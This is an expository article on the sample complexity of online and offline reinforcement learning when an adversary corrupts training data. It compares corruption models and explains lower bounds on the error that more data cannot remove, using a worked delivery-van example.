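# Sample complexity of online and offline reinforcement learning under data corruption

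## Learning from interaction and learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow. The program, or learner, does not know in advance how its surroundings respond to its actions and must learn this from data. Its sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose expected reward is within a chosen distance of the best possible. An online learner chooses its own actions, observes the results, and can change what data it collects next. An offline learner receives a dataset that someone else collected earlier, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and must produce a policy without trying any actions itself.

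Online and offline learners may both face data corruption, in which an adversary falsifies part of the data, for instance through fake reviews or click fraud. Measuring the damage requires knowing what each learner achieves on uncorrupted data, where their results already differ.

### The episodic Markov decision process

Most of the theory uses the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions, and a horizon of H steps per episode. At step h, the learner observes the state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1. The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a), which depends only on the step, the current state, and the action. After H steps, a new episode starts.

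Suppose a firm sends out one delivery van each morning. At step 1 the van is at the depot, and the learner chooses the highway or the back road. Neither choice earns a reward. The van reaches the customer on time with probability 0.6 by the highway and 0.8 by the back road. At step 2 the driver either hands over the parcel directly or phones first. A direct handover earns 1 if the van is on time and 0.2 if it is late, while phoning first earns 0.5 in both cases. The problem has three states (depot, on time, late), two actions in each state, and H = 2.

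The value V_h^π(s) of a policy π is the total reward it can expect from step h onwards, starting in state s. The action value Q_h^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation links each step to the next:

Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) · V_{h+1}^π(s′), with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

For the best policy, V*_h(s) is the largest Q*_h(s,a) over all actions, so anyone who knows the probabilities can solve the problem backwards from the last step. An on-time van is worth 1, and a late one is worth 0.5 because the driver's best action is then to phone. The highway is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the back road is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The best policy is to take the back road and phone if late.

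### Suboptimality and regret

A policy's suboptimality is how far its expected return falls below that of the best policy. A learner that always takes the highway but acts correctly at step 2 has a suboptimality of 0.1. One can also measure suboptimality against any other named policy, called the comparator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) do this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* because a dataset may contain too little information about the best policy to make it a fair target.

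The usual measure for an online learner is regret, the sum of suboptimality over all T episodes. If the learner takes the highway on 200 of 1,000 mornings and otherwise acts optimally, its regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20. Regret includes the reward lost to experiments, which the suboptimality of a final policy leaves out.

A regret bound still yields a bound on the suboptimality of a single policy. Dividing the regret by T gives the average suboptimality of the policies the learner used, which is 0.02 here. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore output the policy from one episode chosen at random. When every episode starts in the same state, the expected suboptimality of this policy equals the average. If regret grows like √T, the average falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The conversion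 does not work in reverse, since a learner can end with an excellent policy after accumulating large regret. Comparisons between online and offline learners therefore have to use suboptimality.

### How an online learner explores

An online learner must choose between the action that looks best and actions it knows little about. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle behind most provably efficient algorithms. Its algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), is for the tabular setting, where the learner can keep a separate entry for every state and action. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likens this setting to a bandit, a one-step problem with a few actions and no states to move between. No structure links the entries,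 so the learner must learn about each one separately.

Before each episode, UCBVI counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the counts to estimate transition probabilities. It adds a bonus to each reward, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits to that state and action. It then solves the Bellman equation backwards from the last step using these rewards, capping each value at the largest total reward possible in the remaining steps, and follows the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state at each step.

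The bonus keeps the estimates above the true optimal values with high probability, so the loss in an episode cannot exceed the overestimate for the chosen actions, which is of the order of their bonuses. For H = 1, the rate follows from adding up the bonuses. If the learner visits a state-action pair n times, the bonuses for that pair add up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. The sum of the 2√n terms over all SA pairs is largest when the T visits are spread evenly, and it then equals 2√(SAT).

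With longer episodes, the rate becomes √(SAH³T), and no algorithm can beat that order on every problem once T exceeds SAH. Here T is the number of episodes, but *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) uses T for the total number of steps, which changes the powers of H but not the √(SAT) factor.

UCBVI reaches the optimal order only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is ten billion for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed this delay with a modified optimistic algorithm that is optimal for every T, up to logarithmic factors. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy with suboptimality ε. They also point out that a learner with a simulator, which can sample any state and action at will, needs the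 same order of data in the worst case, so having to reach a state to learn about it does not worsen the worst-case rate.

In *Closing the Log Gap*, published in October 2026, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed the remaining logarithmic factors by proving an expected regret of order √(SAH³T) for large T. Their bonuses are small enough that the estimates sometimes drop below the true optimum, so strict optimism is convenient for proofs but not necessary.

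### Linear MDPs

A table is useless when there are more states than the learner can ever visit. The most common remedy is the linear MDP. The learner knows a feature map φ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and both parts of the model are linear in it:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩,

with μ_h and θ_h unknown. It follows that the action values of every policy are linear in φ too, so the learner can estimate them by regression. The tabular setting is the special case in which each pair has a coordinate of its own and d = SA. For the van, d = 6.

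The algorithm of Jin and colleagues (2019) replaces the visit count with the matrix Λ, the sum of φφᵀ over past data plus a small multiple of the identity. Its bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. The regret is of order √(d³H⁴T), with T in episodes, and does not depend on the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) lowers this to d√(H³T), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = SA, this bound exceeds the tabular one by a factor of √(SA), so a dimension factor in a linear result does not carry over directly to the tabular setting.

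### What a dataset covers

An offline learner cannot collect more data where it is scarce, so its guarantees depend on what the dataset contains. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and let the feature covariance matrix Σ_ν be the average of φφᵀ under ν. Zhang and colleagues (2021) use two measures of coverage.

Uniform coverage ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν. It is positive only if the data contain every feature direction, and it cannot exceed 1/d when feature vectors have length at most 1. For the depot decision alone, suppose the firm's log holds 95 highway mornings for every 5 back-road mornings. The two actions have features (1,0) and (0,1), so Σ_ν is diagonal with entries 0.95 and 0.05, and ξ is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

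The relative condition number κ compares the data with one comparator policy. If Σ̃ is the feature covariance matrix under that policy, then

κ = sup_w (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣ_νw).

In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio of how often the comparator visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain that pair. It is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for the policy that always takes the highway, and 1/0.05 = 20 for the policy that always takes the back road. The back-road policy is better, but the log covers it badly. If the log contained no back-road mornings, ξ would be 0 and κ would be infinite for the back road, but κ would be 1 for the highway, and an offline learner might still match the highway policy.

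### Why pessimism suits the offline learner

Suppose the log also contains one trip on a third route, which is worth 0.5 on average, and that trip happened to go well and earned 1. A learner that picks the route with the highest average reward in the log will choose this one. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. The policy and the estimation errors depend on the same data, so the learner tends to select actions whose value it has overestimated. An online learner would make more trips on the route, which would bring the average down, but an offline learner can't collect more data to correct the estimate.

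The offline algorithm runs the same backward recursion as the online one but subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it, so an action has to look good even under an unfavourable reading of the data. A simple penalty is 0.5/√n, the largest standard error that the mean of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 can have. The lucky route then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With 95 highway trips averaging 0.8 and 5 back-road trips averaging 0.9, the highway scores 0.75 and the back road 0.68. The learner picks the highway, which is suboptimal by 0.1. If the averages and the 95-to-5 split stay the same, it switches to the back road at about 300 records.

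In the one-step case, the guarantee follows from three inequalities. Let Γ(a) be the penalty for action a, and suppose it is at least as large as the estimation error. The true value of the chosen action is at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least the penalised estimate of the best action a*, because the learner chose the action with the highest penalised estimate. The penalised estimate of a* is at least its true value minus 2Γ(a*). The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), regardless of the uncertainty about other actions. For longer episodes, Jin and colleagues (2020) prove the same bound with the penalties summed along the path of the best policy. Coverage of a single good policy is therefore enough, and Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat this as the common basis of this line of theory in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*.

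The same caution can be very harmful online. A pessimistic online learner starting from those 100 records would take the highway, make its highway estimate more certain, and never return to the back road. Its regret would grow by 0.1 every morning.

The following rates are the clean-data baselines, without constants and logarithmic factors. T counts episodes and N counts recorded transitions.

| Learner and setting | Clean-data guarantee | Source |
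|---|---|---|
| Online, tabular | regret √(SAH³T) | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
| Online, linear MDP | regret d√(H³T) | *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* |
| Offline, linear MDP, uniform coverage | suboptimality H³d / (ξ√N) | Zhang and colleagues (2021) |
| Offline, linear MDP, one comparator covered | suboptimality (H²d + H^2.5·√d) · √(dκ/N) | Zhang and colleagues (2021) |

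Both offline errors fall as 1/√N times a coverage factor, but coverage affects them to different degrees. Changing the split from even to 95/5 lowers ξ tenfold, so the bound based on ξ requires a hundred times as many records for the same error. The bound based on κ requires only 19 times as many records to compete with the back road (κ = 20) as with the highway (κ = 1.05).

### The gap on honest data

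When divided by T, the online rates fall as one over the square root of the sample size, as the offline rates do. Under weaker assumptions than a linear MDP, the offline learner can do far worse than the online learner even when none of the data are corrupted.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considers problems without a fixed horizon, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t for some γ below 1. Only the optimal action values are linear in the features. An oracle that knows the whole class of problems, but not which one it faces, chooses the best places to collect data. The offline learner then sees the exact rewards and transition probabilities there. Even with this help, it needs a dataset exponential in d when γ is close to 1.

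In the hard problems, the start state offers a safe action worth 1/2 and a continuum of others, each a point in a d-dimensional ball. These others yield no reward, except possibly in a tiny cap of the ball around an unknown direction. Exponentially many such caps fit in the ball, so a plan fixed in advance misses at least one unless it is exponentially large, and the learner cannot tell whether the missed cap yields reward. But the transition probabilities depend on the hidden direction, so an online learner can infer it from its first trials and then test the cap, and d + 1 policies suffice. This difficulty is specific to the infinite horizon. With H steps and equally exact feedback, dH well-chosen queries solve the linear problem.

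Offline learning can require many samples even when the data are well placed. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the data cover everything any policy can reach, to within a constant factor of 16, and that the learner has a list of two candidate value functions, one of them correct. Any offline algorithm still needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid a large error, where S is the number of states. In their construction, one action at the start has a known value, and the other leads into a hidden subset of a large group of states. The dataset mixes this subset with states that no policy can reach, in proportions that make the overall frequencies of subsequent outcomes the same whether the second action is good or bad. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs evidence about individual states, and the amount it needs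 grows with the number of states. An online learner can try the second action repeatedly and average the returns, and the number of trials it needs does not depend on S. The gap between offline and online sample requirements therefore grows without bound as S increases.

In both constructions, the offline learner fails because its data either lacks the decisive information or mixes it with irrelevant states. Neither failure can occur in a finite-horizon linear MDP with positive ξ, or with finite κ for a good comparator, and the offline bounds in the table go to zero as N grows. If the best achievable error in those settings stays above zero however large the dataset becomes, the falsified records are the cause.

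## What the adversary may change, and what it sees first

A corruption model specifies what the adversary may change, what it sees before it acts, and its budget. How much false records can mislead a learner depends on these choices, so a guarantee proved in one model may not hold in another.

Suppose the van firm's log covers 10,000 mornings, with 9,500 highway trips that earned 0.8 on average and 500 back-road trips that earned 0.9. The corruption fraction ε is 0.01, or 100 mornings.

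### Editing a finished dataset

In the offline model of Zhang and colleagues, the clean dataset contains N transitions (s,a,r,s′) whose state-action pairs are drawn independently from a distribution ν. The adversary inspects the whole dataset and may then replace any εN transitions. It may invent every part of a replacement, including the state and the action, and may set the reward to any real number. The learner sees only the resulting dataset.

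This model lets the adversary use its whole budget on a rare state-action pair. If it changes 100 highway rewards by 1 each, the highway average moves by about 0.01. If it lowers 100 back-road rewards from 1 to 0, the back-road average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the better route looks worse. Those 100 records are 1 per cent of the log but 20 per cent of the back-road records. With S states and A actions, at least one pair makes up no more than 1/(SA) of the data, so the false share of that pair's records can reach SAε. The adversary could also replace 100 highway records with trips on a route that no van has taken, and the log would then appear to cover that route.

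*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that seeing the sample first helps the adversary by at most a polynomial factor in the sample size, for statistical problems with independent samples. The comparison is with a blind adversary, which must choose a corrupted distribution before anyone draws the sample. To limit the advantage, the learner requests a much larger sample and runs its algorithm on a random subset, so the adversary cannot know which records the algorithm will use. Some tasks do need extra data. For example, if the adversary can only delete records, estimating how many of m possible values a distribution takes requires about √m samples against the blind adversary and about m against the one that sees the sample. The attack on the rarest pair works for a blind adversary too, because it requires only ν.

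### Intervening while the learner acts

The offline definition must be extended for online learning to specify what the adversary knows at each moment and whether it moves before the learner. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes an adversary that knows the MDP and the learning algorithm and observes the whole history. At each step, the learner acts, the environment produces a reward and a next state, and the adversary sees all three before deciding whether to replace the reward and next state. The false reward may again be any real number and the false next state any state, but the adversary cannot change the learner's action.

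The adversary may corrupt at most εK of K episodes, and it may change every step within each of these. Lykouris and colleagues also limit the number of corrupted episodes, but they set the limit as a total, C, rather than a fraction. Their guarantees become too weak to be useful if C grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

A live adversary can target a rare pair by waiting for it, but the learner influences how rare the pair is. If the learner takes the back road on 5,000 of the 10,000 mornings, 100 false rewards move the back-road average by 0.02 instead of 0.2. The adversary may do best to corrupt the rewards from the first 100 back-road trips, when the learner has no true rewards to compare them with.

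### Adding up the size of the changes

Counting corruptions treats a reward that is wrong by 0.01 the same as one that is wrong by 1, so total corruption adds up the sizes of the changes instead. In a one-step problem, it is the sum over rounds of the distance between the corrupted mean reward and the true one. In an MDP, the adversary may also change transitions, so the measure needs a common unit for both. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses the Bellman operator 𝒯 for this. The operator is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and it turns a value function V for the next step into action values 𝒯V for the current one.

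If the adversary changes the rewards and transition probabilities in episode t, the operator becomes 𝒯_t. The corruption in that episode is

c_t = H · sup_{s,a} sup_V |(𝒯V)(s,a) − (𝒯_tV)(s,a)|,

where V ranges over all functions with values between 0 and 1. The total is the sum of c_t over episodes. Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that each step earns at most 1/H and a whole episode at most 1.

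Suppose the adversary lowers the back road's chance of an on-time arrival from 0.8 to 0.6 for one morning. The true values are 1 for on time and 0.5 for late, so the action value falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The supremum uses the least favourable V, which is 1 for on time and 0 for late, so the gap is 0.2. With H = 2, c_t is 0.4.

The adversary moves first in each episode, choosing the false rewards and transitions for episode t from the history up to episode t−1. The false rewards must stay within the normal range, which limits c_t to 2H. When the clean rewards are bounded, this restriction loses little generality, because the learner can clip any reward outside the possible range. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) clips rewards in the same way for one-step problems with linear rewards. Its clean observations lie between −2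 and 2, so clipping to that range limits the error from any false reward to 4. Clipping does not help against a false next state, because the learner cannot rule out any state in advance.

c_t is the largest change over all pairs, so altering one rare pair uses up budget in every episode where the change is in force, even if the learner doesn't visit that pair. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) counts the change only at the pairs the learner visits. Its adversary sees the action before acting and can save its budget for rare pairs. Ye and colleagues (2023) use a similar measure for offline data, counting the change at the pairs the data collector visited.

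### Leaving the targets to chance

In the Huber model, which comes from robust statistics, chance determines which samples the adversary may corrupt. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses a version in which a coin flip at each step decides whether the adversary may replace the observed reward. A second flip, with its own probability, decides the same for the observed next state. Each flip is independent of earlier steps. When a flip allows it, the adversary may use the whole history to choose any real number as the reward or any state as the next state. It cannot change the current state or action. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) uses the same rule for bandits, with one flip per round.

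With a reward-corruption probability of 0.01, the firm's log would contain 100 false rewards on average, only about 5 of them on the back road. Changing each of these rewards by 1 would move the average by about 0.01 on either route, because a pair with fewer records also has proportionally fewer false ones. So when only rewards are corrupt, the lasting error in Maity and Mitra's guarantee does not depend on how rarely a pair appears in the data.

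*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) describes an adversary that corrupts a fixed share of the data as more powerful than a Huber adversary, whose share is ε only on average. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) handles Huber data with a method built for a fixed share, after raising that share to 1.5ε. For the firm, this means allowing for 150 false records, and the coin flips produce more than that in fewer than one in 10,000 such logs. A method built for Huber data can't be converted to handle a fixed share in the same way, because a fixed-share adversary can put all 100 false records on the back road.

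Some papers use the name "Huber" for models in which coin flips do not decide which records are corrupted. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), which concerns preference data, uses it for an attacker who inspects the dataset and picks the records to change. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a model in which an ε fraction of records may have false rewards and next states.

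| Model | When the adversary acts | What it may change | Limit | Can it target rare pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | After collection, with all records in view | The whole transition | Number of records | Yes |
| Live episodes | After each action and its outcome | Reward and next state | Number of episodes | Yes, by waiting |
| Total corruption, all pairs | Before each episode | Rewards and transition probabilities | Sum of largest changes | Yes, but at the full price in every episode |
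| Total corruption, visited pairs | After each action | Rewards and transition probabilities | Sum of changes at visited pairs | Yes |
| Huber | When a coin flip allows it | Observed reward and next state | Probability per sample | No |

### Strong and weak adversaries

The two versions of total corruption correspond to strong and weak adversaries. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) explains the distinction in two equivalent ways.

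One way to distinguish adversaries is by when they set each round's limit on how far the mean reward may move. A strong adversary sets it after seeing the learner's action, and a weak adversary sets it before.

The other is about accounting. Every adversary writes down a plan before the learner acts, with an entry c_t(a) for the change it will make if the learner chooses action a. Only the measure of the total differs:

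C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)| and C∞ = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)|.

C adds up the corruption on the actions the learner actually chose, and C∞ adds up the largest entry in each round's plan.

These agree because a strong adversary that reacts to the learner's action could instead use the history to list, before the learner moves, the change it would make for each possible action. Only the change for the chosen action takes effect, and C counts just that change. A weak adversary's limit must hold whatever the learner does, so it has to cover the largest change on the list. C never exceeds C∞, so a guarantee that grows with C still holds when C∞ replaces C, but a guarantee in terms of C∞ does not imply one in terms of C.

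Suppose the learner takes the back road at random with probability 0.05 each morning. For the first 2,000 mornings, the adversary plans to subtract 1 from the back-road reward and leave the highway alone. The plan affects about 100 trips, so C is about 100, but C∞ is 2,000. If C∞ could be at most 100, the plan could last only 100 mornings and would affect about 5 trips.

The difference matters most for algorithms that use importance weighting. To estimate an action's average reward without bias, such an algorithm divides each observed reward by the probability of the action and enters zero in rounds when it chose another action. Changing a back-road reward by 1 therefore shifts that round's estimate by 1/0.05 = 20. A weak adversary has to spend one unit of budget every morning to cause this shift on one morning in 20, so the average shift is 1 per unit. A strong adversary waits for the back-road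 mornings and shifts the estimate by 20 per unit. Di and Gu identify this amplification as the main obstacle to robust algorithms of this kind. Their adversary also sees the noise in the reward before it acts. For linear bandits with a fixed reward function, Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible regret grows with dC when corruption is measured by C, and with √d·C∞ when it is measured by C∞.

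A weak adversary is weaker than a strong one only if the learner randomises. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict the next action and set the planned corruption for every other action to zero, so C∞ equals C. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that random actions can mislead an adversary that commits at the start of an episode, but not one that reacts at every step.

This gap is consistent with the equivalence that Blanc and Valiant prove for finished datasets, because their blind adversary differs from the weak adversary here in how its budget is counted. If it falsifies a pair that makes up 5 per cent of the data, it uses only that 5 per cent as budget, whereas C∞ would count the change in every round. An offline learner also has no future actions to keep secret, so it cannot protect itself by randomising which data it collects.

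### Corruption during and after collection

Suppose the van arrives on time one morning, and the log has one transition for the route and one for the delivery. If someone later changes "on time" to "late" in the first transition, only that transition is false, because the second still records an on-time van, a direct handover and a reward of 1.

In the live model, the episode continues from the false state. The van really is late, the driver phones first, and the day earns 0.5. The second transition is recorded accurately, but it would have been different without the interference. In a longer episode, one false next state can alter every later state, action and reward. If the learner also adapts its policy, the interference affects later mornings too, since a few bad back-road trips may lead it to use the highway more often.

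Ye and colleagues (2023) study offline learning from data corrupted in this way. The adversary acts after the data collector chooses an action but before the collector sees the reward and next state. They argue against counting altered transitions, because nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the current step or an earlier one. The Bellman measure avoids this problem by comparing the rules that generate each step. For the late van, it shows corruption at the first step and none at the second.

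Corruption during collection does not always spread to later samples. In Maity and Mitra's model, the adversary falsifies only the learner's observation of the next state. The learner sees the true state and action at the following step, so each false next state damages only one sample.

Attacking during data collection and attacking afterwards each have an advantage for the adversary. During collection, it can redirect whole episodes, but it has to use its budget without knowing what data will come later. An adversary that edits a finished dataset can see every record before choosing what to change, though it cannot alter the actions that were already taken.

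### Converting between ε and C

In a one-step problem with T = 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.01 and changes of size at most 1, the adversary changes at most εT = 100 rounds, so C is at most 100. If it changes all 100 rounds by 0.1 each, C is only 10. If the false rewards are unbounded, C has no limit until the learner clips them.

Total corruption does not determine the corruption fraction. Over T = 10,000 rounds, a total of C = 100 could mean 100 changes of size 1, or a change of 0.01 in every round, in which case the corruption fraction is 1. Total corruption therefore also covers a model that is slightly wrong everywhere. Wei and colleagues define a second total, √(T Σ c_t²), which is 1,000 for the 100 large changes and 100 for the 10,000 small ones.

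The limit of 100 also applies to C, not C∞. An adversary that chooses which 100 rounds to corrupt after seeing the action may have a much larger C∞, as in the plan that ran for 2,000 mornings.

With longer episodes, the two quantities may have different units. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, a 2026 paper on corrupted losses, adds up the largest change at every step, so the total can reach HT. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, fully corrupting 1 per cent of episodes gives a total of up to 1,000. Ye and colleagues (2023) convert their total ζ over n episodes by setting ε = ζ/(nH), which again gives 0.01, but as a share of steps rather than episodes. Those 1,000 corrupted steps could be spread across 1,000 episodes, which is 10 per cent of the total. In the scaling of Wei and colleagues, 100 corrupted episodes can give a total of 2H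 × 100 = 2,000, although the learner can lose at most 1 unit of reward in each.

### Problems in which the data are honest

In all these models, the adversary corrupts the training data, and the learned policy then runs in the uncorrupted environment. In a test-time attack, the training data are clean and the attacker interferes with the finished policy, for example by falsifying its observations. A method that protects against one kind of attack does not necessarily protect against the other.

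Distributionally robust reinforcement learning also starts from uncorrupted data, but it assumes that the deployment environment may differ from the one that produced the data. The learner looks for a policy that does well in the worst environment within some distance of the original. If roadworks might slow the back road next year, choosing the highway could be right even though the log correctly shows that the back road is better in the original environment. That choice loses 0.1 every morning when suboptimality is measured in the original environment. Zhang and colleagues make this point about robust control, where policies are often suboptimal even when nothing has gone wrong.

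Adversarial MDPs are easy to confuse with corruption, because in both cases an adversary may alter the rewards in every episode. In an adversarial MDP, the altered rewards are the real ones, and regret is calculated from them. Under corruption the altered rewards are false, so a learner that maximises them can have high regret in the true environment.

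## The error that more data cannot remove

More clean data reduces random error because high and low rewards average out. False rewards don't average out if the adversary pushes them all in the same direction, and an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data can corrupt more records as the dataset grows. Some suboptimality, called the error floor, therefore remains however much data the learner has.

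A lower bound on the error that more data cannot remove applies to every algorithm. The usual proof takes two environments with different best policies and constructs an attack that makes data from one look like data from the other. The learner cannot tell which environment it is in, so it does badly in at least one of them.

### One rare pair and the whole budget

Zhang and colleagues prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no offline algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality below the order of dHε in a linear MDP, where ε is the share of transitions that the adversary may replace. The proof uses the tabular case, in which d = SA.

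Suppose a problem has 100 state-action pairs, the dataset has 100,000 transitions, and ε is 0.001, so the adversary may change 100 records. At least one pair has no more than 1,000 records. If the adversary makes all 100 changes there, it corrupts at least 10 per cent of that pair's records. With rewards of 0 or 1, this can move the pair's average reward by at least 0.1.

The two environments differ only at this rare pair. Its reward is always 0 in the poor environment, while in the rich environment it is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In both environments, a safe pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and every other pair gives 0.

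A dataset from the rich environment contains about 100 records in which the rare pair has reward 1. The adversary changes all these rewards to 0, so the dataset looks like clean data from the poor environment. Suppose the learner's policy uses the safe pair with probability q and the rare pair otherwise. Its loss per step is 0.05(1 − q) in the poor environment and 0.05q in the rich one, so it loses at least 0.025 per step in one of them.

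In general, the adversary can falsify a fraction SAε of the records for the rarest pair. That pair then gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε in the rich environment, the safe pair gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε/2, and the loss is at least SAε/4 per step.

The factor H comes from letting the policy collect the same reward repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states as a tree in which half the actions at each state lead down to other states and half return to the same state. At the bottom of the tree, every action returns to the same state. The tree is shallow enough for a policy to reach any state in about H/2 steps and stay there for the rest of the episode. With H = 10, the learner loses at least 5 × 0.025 = 0.125 in one of the two environments. The best policy earns 0.25 in the poor environment and 0.5 in the rich one. The rare state-action pair must lead back to its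 own state. At least half of all pairs do, so this requirement weakens the bound by at most a factor of 2.

The counts in the dataset are random, so the rare pair may have more than 100 rewards of 1, in which case the adversary can't change them all. Zhang and colleagues show that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1/4. A larger dataset doesn't help the learner, because the adversary's budget grows as fast as the number of rewards it must change. If the rare pair gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly below SAε, the attack becomes almost certain to succeed as N grows.

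The false rewards are ordinary zeros, so clipping can't remove them. The attack requires an adversary that can choose its targets, so a Huber adversary can't carry it out.

Rare pairs also appear when an ordinary policy collects the data. Ye and colleagues prove their offline lower bound, which is stated in terms of total corruption, using a tree in which the data collector chooses every action equally often. Each level has A times as many states as the one above, so the expected number of visits to a pair falls by a factor of A per level.

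In a non-tabular linear MDP, a rarely observed direction in feature space plays the role of the rare state-action pair. Once ε exceeds the uniform coverage ξ, the adversary can corrupt all the data in the least observed direction. With 100 equally covered state-action pairs, this happens when ε exceeds 0.01.

### Why a mean is easier to protect

Robust statistics has a much better result for a similar-looking problem, estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian after an adversary has replaced a share ε of the samples. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang et al.) cites an estimator whose error is of order ε√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001 this is about 0.0026, ignoring constants, whether d is 1 or 100.

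Every sample in that problem contains all the coordinates, so the adversary would have to corrupt 10 per cent of the samples to corrupt 10 per cent of the evidence about one coordinate. In a tabular MDP, however, each transition contains evidence about only one state-action pair. The offline learner therefore has to estimate SA separate means from one mixed dataset, and the adversary can use its whole corruption budget on the samples for one of them.

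In robust supervised learning, the error can also stay constant as the dimension grows, because it is usually averaged over the distribution that produced the data. In the example, an error of 0.1 on a pair with 1 per cent of the records adds 0.001 to the average absolute error. With 1,000 pairs and ε small enough, the error on the attacked pair would be ten times larger and its share of the records ten times smaller, so the average would still be ε. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy can choose the misjudged pair at every step, so its loss in the example depends on the full error of 0.1.

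Extra structure can remove some of the error's dependence on d. For example, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives an error bound that need not grow polynomially with d when only a few features matter and the data has uniform coverage.

### An online floor with three states

For online learning, Zhang and colleagues prove in their policy gradient paper that this error has a lower bound of ε/(2(1−γ)). ε is the share of episodes that an adversary may corrupt during learning, and γ is the discount factor, which gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t.

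Both environments have a start state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a bad state that gives 0 forever. From the start, a known action leads to the good state with probability 1/2. An uncertain action leads there with probability (1−ε)/2 in one environment and (1+ε)/2 in the other. The good state has value 1/(1−γ), so choosing the wrong action reduces the expected return by ε/(2(1−γ)), apart from a factor of γ for the delay before the first reward. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the uncertain action leads to the good state with probability 0.495 or 0.505, and the wrong choice reduces the expected return by about 0.05.

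We can see how few episodes the adversary needs to change by letting a random number U between 0 and 1 decide the outcome of the uncertain action. In both environments, the action leads to the good state if U is at most 0.495 and to the bad state if U is above 0.505. The environments differ only for values in between, which occur in 1 per cent of episodes.

The adversary can reproduce this pattern without knowing U. In the less favourable environment, each time the uncertain action leads to the bad state, the adversary substitutes the good state with probability 2ε/(1+ε), or about 0.02. The learner then sees a success rate of 0.505. With probability at least 1/2, the adversary has enough budget to do this throughout the run. When it does, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in, so in one of them it chooses wrongly at least half the time. The overall probability of failure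 is therefore at least 1/4.

More exploration does not help. Even if the learner takes the uncertain action in every episode, the adversary needs to change only a share ε of episodes on average. If the learner takes it less often, the adversary needs fewer changes.

### Is offline learning harder by a factor of d?

The quantity 1/(1−γ) corresponds to the horizon H, so the online bound is of order Hε and the offline bound is of order dHε. Zhang and colleagues point out this contrast in the offline work, but both are lower bounds, which do not show that any algorithm can achieve them. They also note that no known algorithm matched the online bound without extra information. The online example has only three states and two actions, so it could not have shown any dependence on d.

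The offline bound holds even if the learner picks the sampling distribution in advance, provided it doesn't yet know which environment it faces. Its best defence against this attack is to give each of the 100 pairs 1 per cent of the data, and the adversary can still falsify 10 per cent of the records for one of them.

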